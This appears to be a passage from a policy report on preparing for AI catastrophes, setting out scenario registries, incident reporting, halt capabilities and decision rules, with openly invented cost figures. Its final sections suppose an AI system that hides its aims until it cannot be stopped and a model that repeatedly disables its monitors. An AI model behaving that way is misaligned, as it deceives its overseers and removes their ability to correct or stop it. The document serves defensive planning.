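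Companies have little incentive to close the gap because everyone benefits from better preparation while a few organisations pay for it. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avert a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the danger threshold, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI developers similarly do not know how much safety is enough.

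Mengesha's solution is a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, when and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a hospital's plan might depend on an AI system that the developer's plan would shut down. A basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

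The main weakness is that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out. Mengesha suggests that organisations could put up money and forfeit it if they reach their own trigger and fail to act. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has reached a trigger, so surprise exercises would probably be a better test.

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are already preparing for a disaster, but largely for the political response to it. They expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water, and are considering how the public and politicians would turn against them. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow. Many industry insiders told Curi they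 expected such an event within six to twelve months.

OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The account relies heavily on unnamed insiders and does not show that companies neglect technical drills. But educating Congress does not prepare a developer to respond to an emergency such as the loss of a water supply, so planners should ask each developer for evidence that it has practised stopping its systems and warning the people affected.

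Governments need to practise too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A country that discovers this need in an exercise can assign someone to meet it before a real attack.

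### Listing the measures

The planner can now list possible measures and record the same five things about each. The entries below are rough judgements, which a real plan would replace with amounts and dates.

| Measure | Cost | Scenarios it helps in | Lead time | Reversibility | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low | All four kinds | Months | Easy to change | Could reveal weaknesses to attackers |
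| Response teams and exercises | Low | All four, while people can still act | Months | Easy to cut, slower to rebuild | False confidence |
| Hardening of critical systems | Medium to high | Cyberattack, cascading failure, some loss of control | Years | Money is mostly unrecoverable | Higher bills, new faults |
| Biological defences | Medium to high | Biological misuse, natural outbreaks | Months to years | Stocks expire, laboratories remain useful | Laboratory accidents |
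| Ability to halt AI systems | Low to medium | Loss of control, cascading failure, some cyberattacks | Months to years | Easy to remove | Mistaken or malicious shutdowns |
| An actual halt | Very high | Loss of control, misuse of new models | Days if prepared, much longer if not | Can end, but some losses are permanent | Lost benefits, less careful rivals taking the lead |

Incident reporting helps most if it covers more than the leading developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the Hugging Face breach, developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. It also describes a University of Toronto experiment in which AI models that anyone can download powered a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. A reporting system that covers only a few large companies could miss such an attack.

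Much of the work of preparing critical systems is familiar. In an alert of 30 November, CISA explained that AI attack tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attackers did, but let attackers work faster and against more targets (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Ordinary security fixes therefore still work, but organisations have less time to install them.

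Planners should specify which systems they could halt. A developer can stop its own training runs and online services, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Curi notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. Officials will also be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that hospitals and power companies can run without AI, because the shutdown would then not cause a second disaster.

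### Two measures with similar break-even probabilities

Break-even probability is a useful first comparison, but it can make very different measures look alike. Both measures here are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Damage it prevents | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response capacity | $0.5 billion | 10% of $200 billion, or $20 billion | 2.5% |
| Halt | $300 billion | 80% of $10 trillion, or $8 trillion | 3.75% |

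The thresholds are close, but if nothing happens, the halt wastes 600 times as much money. The thresholds also apply to different events. A $200 billion incident is probably much more likely than a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the response capacity may easily meet its threshold while the halt does not.

The planner can also learn more about the response capacity before spending all the money. Exercises can show whether teams restore services faster, and the teams can work on ordinary outages in the meantime. If that work saves $0.3 billion, the break-even probability falls to 1%. The effect of a halt is much harder to test in advance. If a halt prevented only 20% of the damage, perhaps because other countries carried on, its break-even probability would rise to 15%.

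Minimax regret gives no basis for choosing between the two measures. Each would prevent damage worth more than twice its cost, so a planner who considers them separately would adopt both under this rule. The planner would also adopt both under the worst-case rule.

They differ in whether the planner can wait. Suppose that building the ability to halt costs $2 billion, that a usable warning comes before half of all catastrophes, and that a halt at that point would work as well as one today. Suppose also that false alarms trigger a halt in 1% of futures without a catastrophe. The average loss in those futures is then $5 billion, compared with zero without preparation. In futures with a catastrophe, it is about $6,150 billion, compared with $10,000 billion without preparation.

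This ability is worth building if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.13%. Once it exists, halting immediately is better than waiting for a warning only if the probability is above about 7.1%, nearly double the original 3.75%. The threshold rises because the $2 billion investment provides a large part of the protection while avoiding the cost of a halt in most futures without a catastrophe. If a warning never came, the money would be wasted and the threshold for an immediate halt would stay at 3.75%.

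### Matching rules to measures

Using one rule for the whole plan would therefore be a mistake. The matching below combines methods that planners have used for floods, dams, electricity and water, and nobody has tested the combination on AI.

| Kind of measure | How to decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and useful in many scenarios | Buy it now | Incident reporting, response teams, exercises |
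| Costly, but able to wait for a warning | Prepare it now and set a trigger | Halting a company's training runs or services |
| Effect can be estimated | Use expected value, with a range of probabilities | Backups for hospitals, disease surveillance |
| Prevents irreversible harm that may come without warning, at a tolerable cost | Use worst-case reasoning | Blocking help with biological weapons, securing model weights against theft |

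Cheap measures still need a total budget, because fifty of them can cost as much as one expensive programme. The planner should compare measures that guard against the same danger and drop any that add little to the others. A cheap measure can also do serious harm. For example, a shutdown switch that attackers could use would need much stronger security before anyone installed it.

If a measure can wait, the plan needs a trigger that leaves enough time to carry it out, and someone with the authority to act on that trigger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without them, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing over whether the incident is an emergency.

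Expected value works best for measures such as hospital backups, because planners can count outages and price equipment. Where planners have only a range of probabilities, they should calculate expected value at both ends. If the best option changes within the range, minimax regret is a useful second check, as long as planners identify which scenario determines the answer.

Worst-case reasoning should be the exception, used only when a precaution is tolerable and would substantially improve the worst outcome. A precaution is tolerable if the people it burdens could accept it even if the danger never appeared. For example, researchers might accept losing access to a few kinds of biological advice, especially if they can apply for an exemption.

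Finally, the planner should test the measures together. A plan could pass every separate test and still fail if the response team depends on a network that the plan would shut down.

### A case where the rules still disagree

The hardest case is an AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. This seems to call for worst-case reasoning, because waiting for a warning would be useless and the harm would be irreversible. But people will disagree about whether a halt costing $300 billion is tolerable. Some would consider that sum, a little less than 1% of American GDP, a modest price for protection against catastrophe. Someone who needed a treatment that AI might have found would probably disagree.

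Suppose the planner thinks the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Engineers also propose a narrower halt, which pauses the training of more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. It would cost $60 billion and prevent 40% of the damage.

| Option (invented, $ billion) | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 5% | Loss in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
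| Narrow halt | 120 | 360 | 6,060 |
| Full halt | 320 | 400 | 2,300 |

Expected value favours no halt at 1% and the narrow halt at 5%. The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour the full halt. A planner who minimises the highest expected loss within the range would choose the narrow halt, as would one who uses Voorhoeve's formula and gives both ends of the range equal weight.

The narrow halt is the most defensible choice on these figures. At the low end of the range it loses only $20 billion more than doing nothing, and at the high end it saves $140 billion. It has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 1.5% and 6%.

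But this conclusion depends on estimates that people have good reason to dispute. If rivals carried on and the narrow halt prevented only 10% of the damage, its break-even probability would rise to 6%, and it would no longer be worthwhile anywhere in the range. If the loss were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the full halt would have the lowest expected loss throughout the range. Someone who fears human extinction could reasonably insist on a figure at least that large.

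The planner cannot settle that disagreement by choosing a different rule. But the planner can give elected officials the figures on which the decision depends, the consequences of each error, and the narrower option as well as the two extremes. The officials then have to decide how much to sacrifice for protection that may not work.

### Reviewing the plan

Forecasts of AI progress changed substantially within three months in 2026, so London's five- and ten-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI preparedness. A reasonable starting point is to check incidents and trigger points every three months and recalculate the whole plan every year. A serious incident or a large jump in what models can do should prompt an immediate review.

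The yearly review could borrow from the American terrorism insurance programme. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends adapting the programme's annual data collection, which combines a kind of war-gaming with insurance underwriting. Each year, the government could ask AI developers, cloud companies and hospitals to estimate their losses in the same AI scenario. Large differences between their estimates would show where their assumptions conflicted.

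At every review, someone who does not run a measure should decide whether to expand, keep, reduce or end it. Otherwise the plan could grow after every alarm and never shrink, much like the network standards in New South Wales.

The planner should also check what would change if the probabilities were ten times higher or lower. Prominent estimates are not reliable enough for the planner to skip this step. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a figure of 10–20% but also told CNN that anyone making such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

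The next table uses the invented response capacity and full halt. It assumes again that a usable warning comes before half of catastrophes.

| | Ten times lower | Central estimate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a $200 billion incident | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Response capacity | Not worth its cost for AI incidents alone | Fund it | Expand it if more money would help |
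| Ability to halt | Falls just short of its cost | Build it | Use it now |
| Full halt | No | Only after a warning | Now, by expected value |

If the planner follows the central estimate and the true probabilities are ten times lower, the country wastes at most $2.5 billion on response capacity and the ability to order a halt, plus the cost of any false alarm. If the true probabilities are ten times higher, the country already has trained teams and can order a halt quickly. A planner who began with the lowest estimates would have saved the $2.5 billion but might need years to catch up.

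When the estimates fall, the planner should shrink the response team but keep enough people to train new members. Ordinary outages may justify that smaller team anyway. When the estimates rise, the planner should recheck whether a halt would work before ordering one. Even when the planner cannot wait for a warning, the full halt is worthwhile at an estimate of 10% only if it prevents at least 30% of the damage.

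A review should not change a probability tenfold without strong evidence. To raise an estimate from 1% to 10%, a finding must be 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A near-miss that resulted from a badly configured test computer would be much too weak, because people make such mistakes whether or not a catastrophe is coming. A model that repeatedly disabled its monitors in ordinary use, after its developers had tried to correct it, might be strong enough evidence.
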